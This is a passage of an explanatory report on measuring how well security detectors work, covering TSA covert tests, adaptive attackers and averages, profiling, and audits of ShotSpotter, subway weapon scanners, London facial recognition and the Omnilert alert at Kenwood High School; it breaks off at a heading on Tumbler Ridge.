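TSA had a warning about this in 2015, when a contractor repeated the local tests and officers did worse. The agency concluded that its earlier pass rates were probably too high, GAO reported in 2016. But TSA kept giving local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance, and did not tell that office it was reviewing the quality of those rates until October 2018.

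Keeping a test secret limits how many tests inspectors can run at one airport. Because word spreads quickly, inspectors from TSA headquarters tell the airport's security director only shortly before they start, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round. For one type of attack, they ran 280 tests at larger airports. If those tests were independent and officers detected half the items, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Measuring detection rates for 30 types of attack with the same precision would take 8,400 tests.

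### The record at US airports

TSA began covert testing in September 2002 and had run about 20,000 tests at 450 airports by 2007, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Congressman calls oversight of airport screening 'a waste of money'*. GAO reported that the tests found weaknesses at airports of all sizes, but the detection rates are classified.

GAO also sent its own investigators, and reported in March 2006 that they had carried prohibited items through checkpoints at 21 airports without officers catching them. If each airport counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 13%. American City & County's *Bomb parts easily slip past airports' security* reports that investigators got prohibited items through again in 2007. That round covered 19 airports, which GAO did not choose as a representative sample.

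The best-known figure comes from a leak. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported for ABC News that the inspector general's testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the number to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. That is a detection rate of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%. ABC News wrote of failures at dozens of airports, but Roth later testified that his auditors had visited eight and found consistent results at all of them. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, he also said that TSA's own tests had produced similar results, which makes a fluke unlikely.

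Even so, the 70 attempts may provide much less information than the confidence interval suggests. Nobody outside government knows how many different items and hiding places the auditors used. If they used only two or three, the result is strong evidence only about those.

A follow-up in 2017 again found weaknesses in staff, equipment and procedures. In its unclassified summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) mentions eight recommendations but gives no failure rates. Fortune (2017) reported that when ABC News asked a source whether testers had got through 80% of the time, the source said this was "in the ballpark". If the auditors made 70 attempts in each round, a fall from 96% to 80% would be nearly three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the number of attempts in 2017 is secret, and easier test items could have produced the same fall.

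Checked baggage has a similar record. Roth said that tests in 2014 found no improvement since 2009, despite more than $550 million invested in between. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again lists weaknesses in staff, procedures and equipment, but it gives no numbers.

The most recent known round led to a dispute over secrecy. On 26 August 2025, the inspector general urgently warned the homeland security secretary that a change in passenger screening that summer had created a new weakness, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's office's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and let only 13 people see it, none of them in TSA's leadership. TSA's formal reply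 to the final report was due on 30 January 2026, but the inspector general was still waiting for it in March. The secretary had testified that all the recommendations were already in place, and the inspector general replied that his office had seen no evidence of this. Price (2026) reports in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* that her successor told a House hearing in November 2026 that the policy had never put travellers at risk.

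Outsiders can't judge who is right, because the detection rates, the weaknesses and any analysis of trends are classified. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a published list of detection rates would help an attacker choose what to carry. But it means the public learns numbers mainly from leaks, and people are more likely to leak a shocking result than a reassuring one. Secrecy also removes some of the pressure to fix weaknesses. GAO found that TSA's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a new agency-wide process from 2015, and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

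### Whether testers know too much

TSA's leaders have argued that testers have an unfair advantage. In 2013 the agency's head, John Pistole, called them "super terrorists" who could devise ways to defeat its procedures, according to The New American's *TSA Flunks 96 Percent of Undercover Security Tests*. If real attackers know much less, they will make mistakes that testers avoid, and officers will catch a larger share of them than of testers.

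This is plausible for TSA's own inspectors, whose test items come from specialists in explosives and intelligence. It explains the 2015 result less well. Roth testified that those auditors had no special knowledge or training, and Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, concludes that they were not especially skilled testers. The 2017 testers were secretaries and administrative workers, according to the source quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. The public summaries don't rule out that an auditor received a well-designed item from someone with more expertise. Auditors also have less reason to be nervous than attackers, who risk prison or death, and nervousness might give some attackers away. But a determined group can prepare for months, while an auditor has a few days at each airport.

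Kip Hawley, TSA's head in 2007, had a different objection, that tests of the checkpoint ignore watchlists, air marshals and other layers of security. He called the result "a data point on that one particular thing", as American City & County reported. He was right that a checkpoint's detection rate isn't the chance of stopping a plot. Suppose the other layers stop half of all plots and the checkpoint independently stops 4% of the rest. Together they stop 52%, but the checkpoint adds only two percentage points, so Hawley's argument is a much better defense of aviation security as a whole than of the checkpoint. Roth added that the other layers also have large gaps, since 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence services.

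### Why an average overstates protection

Even if testers imitated attackers perfectly, a checkpoint's average detection rate could still mislead, because attackers can choose how to attack. The argument has three premises:

1. A detection rate is an average over different methods of attack, weighted by how often the testers used each one.
2. An attacker chooses the method that is least likely to fail.
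3. Unless every method is equally easy to detect, the lowest detection rate is below the average.

It follows that the average overstates how well the detector protects against such an attacker. Here is an example with three unspecified methods:

| Method | Share of tests | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% |
| B | 40% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 40% |
| All tests | 100% | 87.5% |

The average is 0.5 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 87.5%, but an attacker who knows to use C faces a detection rate of only 40%. Detecting A every time would raise the average to 90% but make no difference to this attacker. Raising the detection rate for C from 40% to 70% would raise the average about as much, to 90.5%, and would also increase this attacker's risk of detection by 30 percentage points. An operator who looks only at the average would see little difference between the two improvements.

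An average detection rate weights each kind of attack by how often it was tested, and those weights are rarely the ones that matter. Officials who ran TSA's routine tests in 2017 chose what to test mainly by professional judgement. GAO found that TSA's risk assessment listed 20 kinds of attack through lanes for pre-approved travellers, but only one of the 30 test scenarios that year used such a lane. A detection rate averaged over those scenarios mostly reflects what the officials chose to test.

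The second premise is the most open to dispute. Attackers don't have the test results, and many are impulsive or poorly informed. A pupil who brings a gun to school after an argument has probably not compared methods. Attackers also care about more than detection. If C gets through 60% of the time and B only 10%, but B does ten times the damage, an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible would choose B. Organised groups, however, do seem to adapt as the premise describes. According to Roth, many of the September 2001 hijackers were recruited because the intelligence services did not know them.

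The average detection rate is therefore a reasonable estimate for attackers who choose methods without considering the detector, if the tests use each method about as often as those attackers do. The lowest rate is a better estimate for an informed attacker, but it may still be too high if some methods haven't been tested.

Measuring the lowest rate is harder than measuring the average. In a round of 70 tests with the weights above, only seven would use method C. If officers detected three of the seven, the 95% confidence interval for C would run from 10% to 82%. A method can also look weak by chance. If evaluators test ten methods ten times each, and every method has a true detection rate of 90%, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a rate of 70% or less. Evaluators should therefore retest the method that did worst before treating it as a weakness.

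Machine-learning detectors do worse against attackers who adapt than on fixed test sets. The attacks in a test set were usually made without the detector in mind, but attackers who learn how it behaves will use more of whatever it misses. Software also gives the same response to the same input, so anything they learn remains useful until the developers change the model. Yet only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested against adaptive attackers.

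### Profiling and random selection

The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to search. In the late 1990s, US airports began using a system called CAPS, which selected passengers for closer checks if they matched a profile. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for an MIT course, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this was less secure than selecting the same number of people at random. Unlike random selection, a profile tends to treat the same person the same way every time, so a group may be able to learn which of its members the system does not select.

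Suppose a standard check finds 50% of weapons, a closer check finds 90%, and officers have time to give it to 8% of passengers. A good profile might select 40% of attackers for the closer check.

| How officers choose the 8% | Detection rate for attackers who know nothing about the selection | Detection rate for attackers who know they won't match the profile |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 53% | 53% |
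| By profile | 66% | 50% |

The profile is better against uninformed attackers and slightly worse against informed ones. With these numbers, random selection is better overall only if more than 80% of attackers are informed. A less accurate profile would lose its advantage at a smaller share of informed attackers. Chakrabarti and Strauss supported their claim with statistical analysis and computer simulation, which show what could happen under their assumptions but not how often real groups learn about a profile. Random selection also adds little protection in this example, because 92% of people still get only the standard check. Raising the standard check's detection rate from 50% to 60% would protect more against informed attackers than either method of choosing the 8% who get extra screening.

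One reply to Chakrabarti and Strauss is that learning about a system takes time and may bring a group to the attention of the police. Someone who had to carry a real weapon to test method C would have only a 22% chance of getting through three times in a row. This reply is strong where failure means arrest, but if a person can make 50 independent attempts without any penalty, a detector that catches 95% of attempts has a 92% chance of missing at least one. Roth made the same point about airports, where a terrorist "only needs to get it right once".

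Another response is to keep the profile but make other checks unpredictable. Los Angeles International Airport introduced randomised security in 2007. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Randomness at Airport Security* (2007) said that computer scientists have long used randomness to stop an opponent from reliably producing the worst case. In the three-method example, if officers also search one person in five at random and find half of the weapons that the detector missed on those people, the detection rate for C rises from 40% to 46%. The gain is modest, but an attacker can't avoid the random searches by choosing a different person or day.

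### Deterrence and displacement

Detectors may also deter attacks. An attacker who would accept a 10% risk of arrest but not a 40% risk will stay away from a checkpoint that catches 40% of weapons, even if an evaluator would call that rate poor. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a detector with an exaggerated reputation may deter more people than its real detection rate would, at least until a leak like the one in 2015. Deterrence is very hard to measure because an attack that someone decided against leaves no record.

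People deterred by screening may go somewhere else. Schneier, in *Airport Passenger Screening*, argues that if terrorists switch from aircraft to shopping malls, airport security hasn't really solved the problem. Displacement can still be worthwhile if an attack on the new target would do less harm. An attack on an aircraft, for example, can kill everyone on board. But moving a school shooting from the corridor to the queue outside the scanner may save nobody, and it would still appear as a success in an evaluation that counts only weapons inside the building.

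Deterrence and displacement both change the base rate. In the original scanner example, suppose eight of the ten people with weapons stop bringing them once they hear about the scanner.

| | Weapons carried | Weapons found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Eight people stay away | 2 | 1.8 | about 10,000 | 0.018% |
| Eight stay away and the other two use method C | 2 | 0.8 | about 10,000 | 0.008% |

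When the scanner deters people, its precision falls by four-fifths, even though fewer weapons enter the building. Precision falls further if the people who still carry weapons are the ones who adapt. If a school removed the scanner because it found so few weapons, the eight people it had deterred might start carrying them again, so the base rate measured while a detector is running is a poor guide to what would happen without it. The school could not tell from the alerts alone whether those eight people had been deterred, because the scanner would also find fewer weapons if they had kept carrying them and switched to a method it misses.

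## Audits of alerts from deployed detectors

To audit a deployed detector's alerts, auditors take every alert from some period, find out what staff did about each one, and calculate the share that led to evidence of a real event. The audit estimates the detector's precision in ordinary use and shows how much work the alerts create, but it gives almost no information about events the detector missed.

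Many of the best-known audits concern ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that SoundThinking provides to US police forces. When the software flags a bang, a SoundThinking employee listens to the recording, usually for less than a minute, and decides whether to alert the police. The audits therefore measure the precision of the software and its human reviewers together.

### 50,176 alerts in Chicago

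*The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers report an outcome code to the city's dispatch centre when they finish. The audit found codes that probably indicated a gun crime, from reckless shooting to murder, for 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%.

Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding them raises the share with recorded evidence of a gun crime to 10.9%. Counting them all as gun crimes would raise it to 26%, which would still leave about three in four alerts without such evidence. Officers coded 70% of the alerts with an outcome as "Other Police Service", the most common code, which doesn't indicate whether anyone had fired a gun.

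Linking alerts to other records was also difficult. Officers who stop someone after an alert have to write its ten-digit event number on their report, but in about 80% of the reports the auditors matched, officers had written only the last five digits. The auditors kept 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates because some were the only link to a police stop. If one shooting set off three alerts and officers filed one crime report, the share confirmed would be lower per alert than per shooting.

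SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had audited how police used ShotSpotter rather than how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. The data were incomplete, as the inspector general had acknowledged. But those gaps also meant that the city, which had signed a $33 million contract for the tool, couldn't show that most alerts were correct. Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024. In November 2026, its council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

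### New York and later audits

New York's police sort alerts into three groups, which makes their records more informative than Chicago's. Of the 940 alerts they responded to in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and left 771 unconfirmed because they found no evidence either way. These counts come from the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. Police counted an alert as confirmed if they found a gun, cartridge cases, video, a victim or an eyewitness, made an arrest at the scene, or received a 911 call reporting a shooting. In the eight months the auditors sampled, the monthly share of alerts confirmed ranged from 8% to 20%.

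The police objected that these were first impressions from the scene, and that detectives might confirm some alerts later. The police kept no record of how often this happened. They also argued that the system's main benefit was a faster response. The auditors compared alerts with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire and found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert. Published figures had put the difference at about five minutes, but those included slower responses to burglaries and other emergencies.

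The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reached a much higher figure by using a broader definition. It classed 63% of alerts from 2018 to 2023 as "productive", including those after which officers recorded that no report was needed, the outcome of 45% of alerts in the city's data. Only about 17% led to a report or an arrest. Calls to 911 about gunfire had nearly the same results, with 14% leading to reports and 24% unfounded, compared with 16% and 25% for alerts. A low share of confirmed alerts is therefore partly a feature of gunfire reports in general, including those made by people.

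Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, describes the most recent of these analyses. Innocence & Justice Louisiana, an advocacy group, traced 1,399 alerts from a trial in New Orleans to 1,010 separate incidents, about a quarter of which led to a police report.

| City and period | Cases | What counted as confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
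| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 alerts | Outcome code for a probable gun crime | 9.1% |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 alerts | Physical evidence, video, victim, witness, arrest or 911 call | 13% |
| Pittsburgh, 2018 to 2023 | over 3,000 alerts in the peak year | Report or arrest | about 17% |
| New Orleans, June 2025 to February 2026 | 1,010 incidents | Police report | 24.3% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the cities, because a police report in New Orleans is a looser standard than a gun-crime code in Chicago. Even the share of alerts classed as "unfounded" differs for the same product, at 5% in New York and 25% in Pittsburgh. The results also may not apply to other products. On 2 December 2026, Phoenix's council voted to spend up to $6.1 million over five years to keep using a rival system, FireFLY. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*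 (Buchanan, 2026) notes that most studies of gunshot detection have examined ShotSpotter.

### What an unconfirmed alert means

A gunshot alert can be correct even if police find no evidence of a shooting. Someone may fire from a car and drive off with the cartridge cases inside, or fire a revolver, which doesn't eject them. Officers who search a dark street for half an hour can easily overlook a case in the grass. An unconfirmed alert can also be false, because a firework may have triggered it, and a burnt-out firework leaves equally little to find.

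The choice between these conventions matters far more than any difference between cities. New York's figures for June 2023 give three very different results for the same 940 alerts:

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |
| Left out | 122 ÷ 169 | 72% |
| All correct | 893 ÷ 940 | 95% |

SoundThinking's own figure is close to the last of these. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) compares the company's claim of 97% accuracy with Chicago's 9%. The company counted only the errors that its police customers reported, so an alert was treated as correct unless somebody complained. Police have little reason to complain about an alert when they don't know whether it was wrong. If New York's police had reported only 10 of their 47 unfounded alerts, this method would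 have given an accuracy of 99% for June 2023.

The share of alerts that were real shootings depends on how often officers find evidence after a real shooting. Suppose that all 122 confirmed alerts were real. If officers find evidence half the time, there were 244 real shootings among the 940 alerts, a precision of 26%. If they find it a quarter of the time, precision is 52%. Precision would be 95% only if officers found evidence after just 14% of real shootings. If they always find evidence, precision is 13%, but even that isn't a guaranteed minimum, since a 911 caller may have mistaken the firework that set off an alert for a gun.

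Supporters of the technology answer that most gunfire goes unreported, so the absence of a 911 call is weak evidence that an alert was false. In its reply to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) cited a police report that 75–80% of shots-fired incidents in New York lead to no 911 call. An evaluation of ShotSpotter in St. Louis by Southern Illinois University Edwardsville estimated that people report only 10–20% of gunfire, and concluded that the system raises few false alarms and is more likely to miss muffled gunfire.

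These reporting rates allow a rough check on precision. In June 2023, 89 of New York's confirmed alerts had a matching 911 call. If people report 20–25% of gunfire, then between 356 and 445 alerts were for real shootings, or 38–47% of all alerts. If they report only 10%, nearly every alert was real. The calculation assumes that police confirmed every alert that had a matching call, and that the microphones pick up reported and unreported gunfire equally well.

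Estimates of how often people report gunfire can also be circular. A well-known estimate that people in Washington, DC, report 12.4% of gunfire to 911 used ShotSpotter's own alerts as the count of shootings. Any firework that set off an alert but didn't prompt a call would have counted as an unreported shooting. False alarms therefore make more gunfire seem to go unreported, which makes it easier to attribute unconfirmed alerts to unreported gunfire.

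Better evidence would have to come from outside the system. Independent experts could listen to a random sample of recordings mixed with known gunshots and fireworks, without knowing which had set off alerts. Investigators could take a random sample of unconfirmed alerts and search the sites again in daylight. A police force could also leave marked cartridge cases at some sites and count how many its officers find. This would directly measure how often officers find the evidence left by guns that eject their cases.

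### A contract that rewards false alarms

New York's contract with SoundThinking required a score of at least 90%, calculated with this formula:

score = alerts ÷ (alerts + known misses)

Known misses are shootings that police confirmed but that the company didn't report to them. The formula's numerator counts every alert as real gunfire, while a miss counts only if police have confirmed it. The monthly figures for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 1,518 alerts and 213 known misses, which gives a score of 88%. If only 13% of those alerts were for confirmed shootings, the same share as in the whole city in June 2023, the system would have detected 197 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 48%.

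The company could have met the target by raising more false alarms. If it had sent another 1,518 alerts in Manhattan, all for fireworks, the score would have risen to 93%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later made the same criticism, saying that the contract gave the company an incentive to over-report and no penalty for false alerts. The audit also contains a hint of the problem. The auditors chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of the fiscal year, but it had the highest share of confirmed alerts of the months they sampled.

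### Using emergency calls to find misses

An audit can reveal some misses if it includes a second source of reports. Durham, North Carolina, ran ShotSpotter for a year from December 2022, and researchers at Duke University compared its alerts with 911 calls. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* reports that 26% of confirmed gunshots had only an alert, 34% had both, and 40% had only a call, so the sensors missed at least two in five. Of 52 serious incidents, the sensors alerted police to 26, and people called 911 about 50.

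The sensors' detection rate may be lower still, because these counts leave out shots that neither the sensors nor a caller reported. One way to allow for those is to estimate the rate from only the confirmed gunshots that somebody called about. The sensors detected 34 of those 74, or 46%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The estimate is sound if the sensors are equally likely to detect shots that people report and shots that they don't. But loud shots in the open are probably easier for both people and sensors to detect, in which case the true rate is below 46%.

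In Durham, alerts were confirmed more often when there was a second source, a related 911 call. Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024) reports that 91% of the 825 alerts without a related call led to no crime report. The Duke percentages imply that roughly four in ten alerts with a call were confirmed. A call makes it more likely that the shot was real, but it may also make a real shot easier to confirm by directing officers to the right address.

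This method gets weaker if people stop calling 911. In Pittsburgh, 911 reports of gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, while gunshot injuries stayed at around 200 a year. Residents may have started to assume that the sensors would alert the police. If so, the police are now less likely to hear about a shot that the sensors miss, and the number of known misses can fall even if the detector hasn't improved. Some cities also don't keep the records needed for a comparison. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) had no outcome data for incidents that only 911 callers had reported.

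### Weapon scanners in the New York subway

In summer 2024, New York's police tested Evolv weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. The Federal Trade Commission later took action against Evolv over its marketing claims.

A scanner alert is easier to check than a gunshot alert because an officer can search the bag at once, so hardly any scanner alerts should remain unconfirmed. The false-alarm rate was about 4.3%, and if each knife set off one alert, precision was 12 in 130, or 9%. Precision for guns was zero. It is debatable whether finding a knife should count as a success, since many people carry one for work.

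The trial can't show whether the scanners detect guns, because there may have been none to detect. By the rule of three, it shows only that fewer than about one person in 900 passed through with a gun that the scanner and the officers would have found. Riders could also refuse the scan and leave the station, and anyone carrying a gun would have had the most reason to do so. The false-alarm rate is much better established. It was 4.3%, so scanning a million riders would lead to about 43,000 unnecessary searches, or more than 700 hours of work if each took a minute.

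### Behaviour detection at airports

Starting in 2007, the TSA deployed officers at many US airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers gave points for each sign, referred passengers for closer screening if they scored above a threshold, and called the police about some of them. Auditors can count these officers' alerts in the same way as alerts from an automated detector.

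GAO reported in 2010 that officers in this programme, including its early trials, selected about 152,000 passengers between 2004 and 2008, from roughly two billion who boarded at the airports involved. They referred about 14,000 to the police, who arrested around 1,100, or 0.7% of those selected. The largest group of those arrested, 39%, were in the country illegally, and nobody knew of a case in which the programme had caught a terrorist. The arrest count therefore measured how often extra attention from officers uncovers some offence, not how well the programme detected terrorists.

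GAO also found possible misses. At least 16 people who were later accused of involvement in terrorist plots had passed at least 23 times through airports that used the programme. This is weak evidence about detection, because they may have been travelling for ordinary reasons and shown no signs of stress.

Officials later compared passengers selected by behaviour detection with others chosen at random. This is a much better design because the random group shows what officers would find without the detector. The officials concluded that behaviour detection was better than chance at finding high-risk travellers. GAO was unconvinced, partly because the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and might have questioned them less carefully. In 2013 it advised limiting the programme's funding, and in 2017 it found that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of its 36 revised signs.

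### Facial recognition in London

Precision can be very high when the false-alarm rate is low enough, as it was for live facial recognition in London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that 10 of the 2,077 alerts from September 2024 to September 2025 were false. Precision was therefore 99.5%, compared with 0.09% for the imaginary weapon scanner.

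Two differences explain the gap. At least one face in about 1,500 belonged to somebody on the watchlist, a base rate roughly 70 times that of weapons in the scanner example. The false-alarm rate was about 3 in a million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the scanner's. The lower false-alarm rate matters more. At a rate of 1%, the same cameras would have raised about 30,000 false alerts from that year's three million faces, and precision would have been 6%, close to the 7% at the 2017 match in Cardiff.

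Police also partly control the base rate, because they choose the watchlist and the location. The railway police's trial at London stations had a similarly low false-alarm rate but produced no correct alerts. The Met plans to install cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Precision there will depend on how many people on the watchlist walk past.

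Face alerts are also easier to check than gunshot alerts, because an officer can stop the person and ask for identification. The dispute in London is therefore about which event an alert should detect. The police count an alert as correct if the person is on the watchlist, which includes people whom officers only want to check, such as offenders under court restrictions. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Precision is 99.5% for finding people on the watchlist, but 46% for finding people whom police went on to arrest (962 arrests that year).

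Both sides also use the number of faces scanned to support their case. The Met's false alert rate of 0.0003% is a share of all faces scanned. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* divides the 1,010 arrests in 2025 by 3.5 million faces and gets three arrests for every 10,000 people scanned. Both calculations are correct, but someone who considers the scan itself an intrusion will care more about the second, because it shows how many people police scan to make one arrest.

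Eight of the ten false alerts were of Black people. The BBC reported that the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for eight in ten runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance is significant unless Black people made up at least about 44% of the faces scanned. They make up about 13.5% of London's population, though the share is higher in some areas where police use the cameras.

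If 40% of the passers-by were Black, a Black person was six times as likely as anyone else to trigger a false alert. If the crowd matched the city as a whole, a Black person was about 26 times as likely. In either case, an individual's risk was at most about one in 50,000 per face scanned. The watchlist could account for part of the imbalance, though that would not make it any fairer to the people stopped. A false match requires a similar-looking face on the list, so a list with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of being falsely matched.

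### Who bears the burden

The ten false alerts in London affected the people involved relatively little. Police didn't stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Gunshot alerts burden people more, because each one sends armed officers who expect to find somebody shooting.

In New York, officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 investigating alerts that they didn't confirm, or 3.5 hours for each confirmed shooting, counting only one officer per alert. But people had already called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so the police would have known about those anyway. For each of the other 33, officers spent 13 hours on unconfirmed alerts. In New Orleans, officers spent an estimated 932 hours responding to all alerts. The trial area had 14 life-threatening scenes, only four of which had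 no matching 911 call, so the police spent 233 hours for each scene they might not otherwise have heard about. These figures measure only time, and saving a single life could justify many hours.

Counting officer time also leaves out the people police stop while responding. In Chicago, police stopped 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts. They patted somebody down after 825 alerts and recovered a gun after 152, so at least 673 alerts led to a pat-down but no gun. The true counts are probably higher, because the auditors could count only stops that officers had filed under an alert's event number. A keyword search found another 1,366 stop reports that seemed to mention ShotSpotter but were filed under other numbers.

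The auditors read 72 of those reports. In 13 of them, officers wrote that a specific alert prompted the stop and gave its correct number. In ten, officers used the general frequency of alerts in an area to help justify a stop or a search, and only one of those stops led to an arrest. In one of the ten, a man crossing the street made a rude gesture at the officers. They wrote that because there had been many alerts nearby, the heavy object in his pocket might be a gun. They patted him down and found no weapon.

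An unconfirmed alert can affect people long after officers have left the scene. If fireworks set off the sensors on one street every weekend, its residents look more suspicious to the police, even though no one there has fired a gun. Only areas with sensors bear this burden. New York generally placed them where shootings were most common, so the residents who stood to gain most from a faster response also had the most false alarms. A single false alarm can also do far more harm than wasting half an hour. In 2025, police in Baltimore County handcuffed a pupil after a camera system wrongly flagged a crisp packet as a gun.

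## Case reports of false alarms and missed warnings

An audit of thousands of alerts rarely shows why a particular one went wrong. To explain a single incident, investigators and journalists write case reports, which reconstruct it from the alert, or the lack of one, to what people did next. These details matter in the Baltimore County handcuffing, for example, because the school district's safety staff had already decided that there was no gun by the time police reached the pupil.

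### Kenwood High School, October 2025

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, software that searches video from existing security cameras for objects that look like guns. The district introduced it in 2023 and had connected more than 7,000 cameras by spring 2024. Omnilert's monitoring staff check each alert first. If they forward it, the district's safety staff either validate it and call the police or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the notifications, but only for information.

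On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
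| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why a cancelled alert still led to an armed response. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text message about the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

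Sending an alert to more people raises the chance that one of them will make this mistake. If each of 15 recipients had a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling for help, about 14% of cancelled alerts would lead to a call. The true figure must be far lower, but the inspector general advised the district to review how many people receive alerts. The other recommendations were to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages and to hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the district's claim that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, because the district had no attendance logs.

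The inspector general also rejected the popular story that the software mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip. A company spokesperson had instead blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

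Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it detects objects and doesn't use race or gender. This is weak evidence, because software that never receives a person's race can still raise more false alarms for one group, for example if its training images included fewer people with dark skin. Testing for this requires false-alarm rates for each group, which one alert can't provide. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which is a question about the principal's judgement rather than the software.

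*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), an article produced with an AI assistant, reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. The district still received thousands of alerts in two years, and fewer than 1% of them required police. At these rates, for every 100,000 objects flagged, about 4,000 would reach the district and fewer than 40 would require police.

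Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege in their complaint that more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some alerts were for replica guns or for objects that deserved a closer look. Both can be right because they count different events. If staff called the police about every real gun they saw, fewer than 1% of alerts were for real guns (apart from any set off by a police officer's own weapon). If alerts for anything that looks like a gun count as correct, precision was higher, but nobody has published the figure.

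The complaint also says that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. If so, the number was probably a score for how closely the image resembled a gun, not the chance that there was one.

Other claims in the suit remain allegations. According to the students' account, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars arrived, several of the eight officers had their guns drawn, and officers made all four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. As the officers left, one allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, saying "that would have been a real problem." The students want damages and a court order stopping the district and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate checks and training.

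Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it on for human review. This is a fair defence of the original alert, which the reviewers dealt with in two minutes, but it is less convincing for the whole product, because investigators found that the design of its notifications could hide a cancellation. The district said the report confirmed its own review. It retrained administrators and police and agreed to adopt the recommendations.

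Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over an alleged missed detection. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville. A pupil injured in the attack alleges that Omnilert's system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting. No court has ruled on this, and the complaint itself mentions camera placement, lighting, distance and how much of the gun was visible. The system could not have detected the gun if it was never in a camera's view.

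### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

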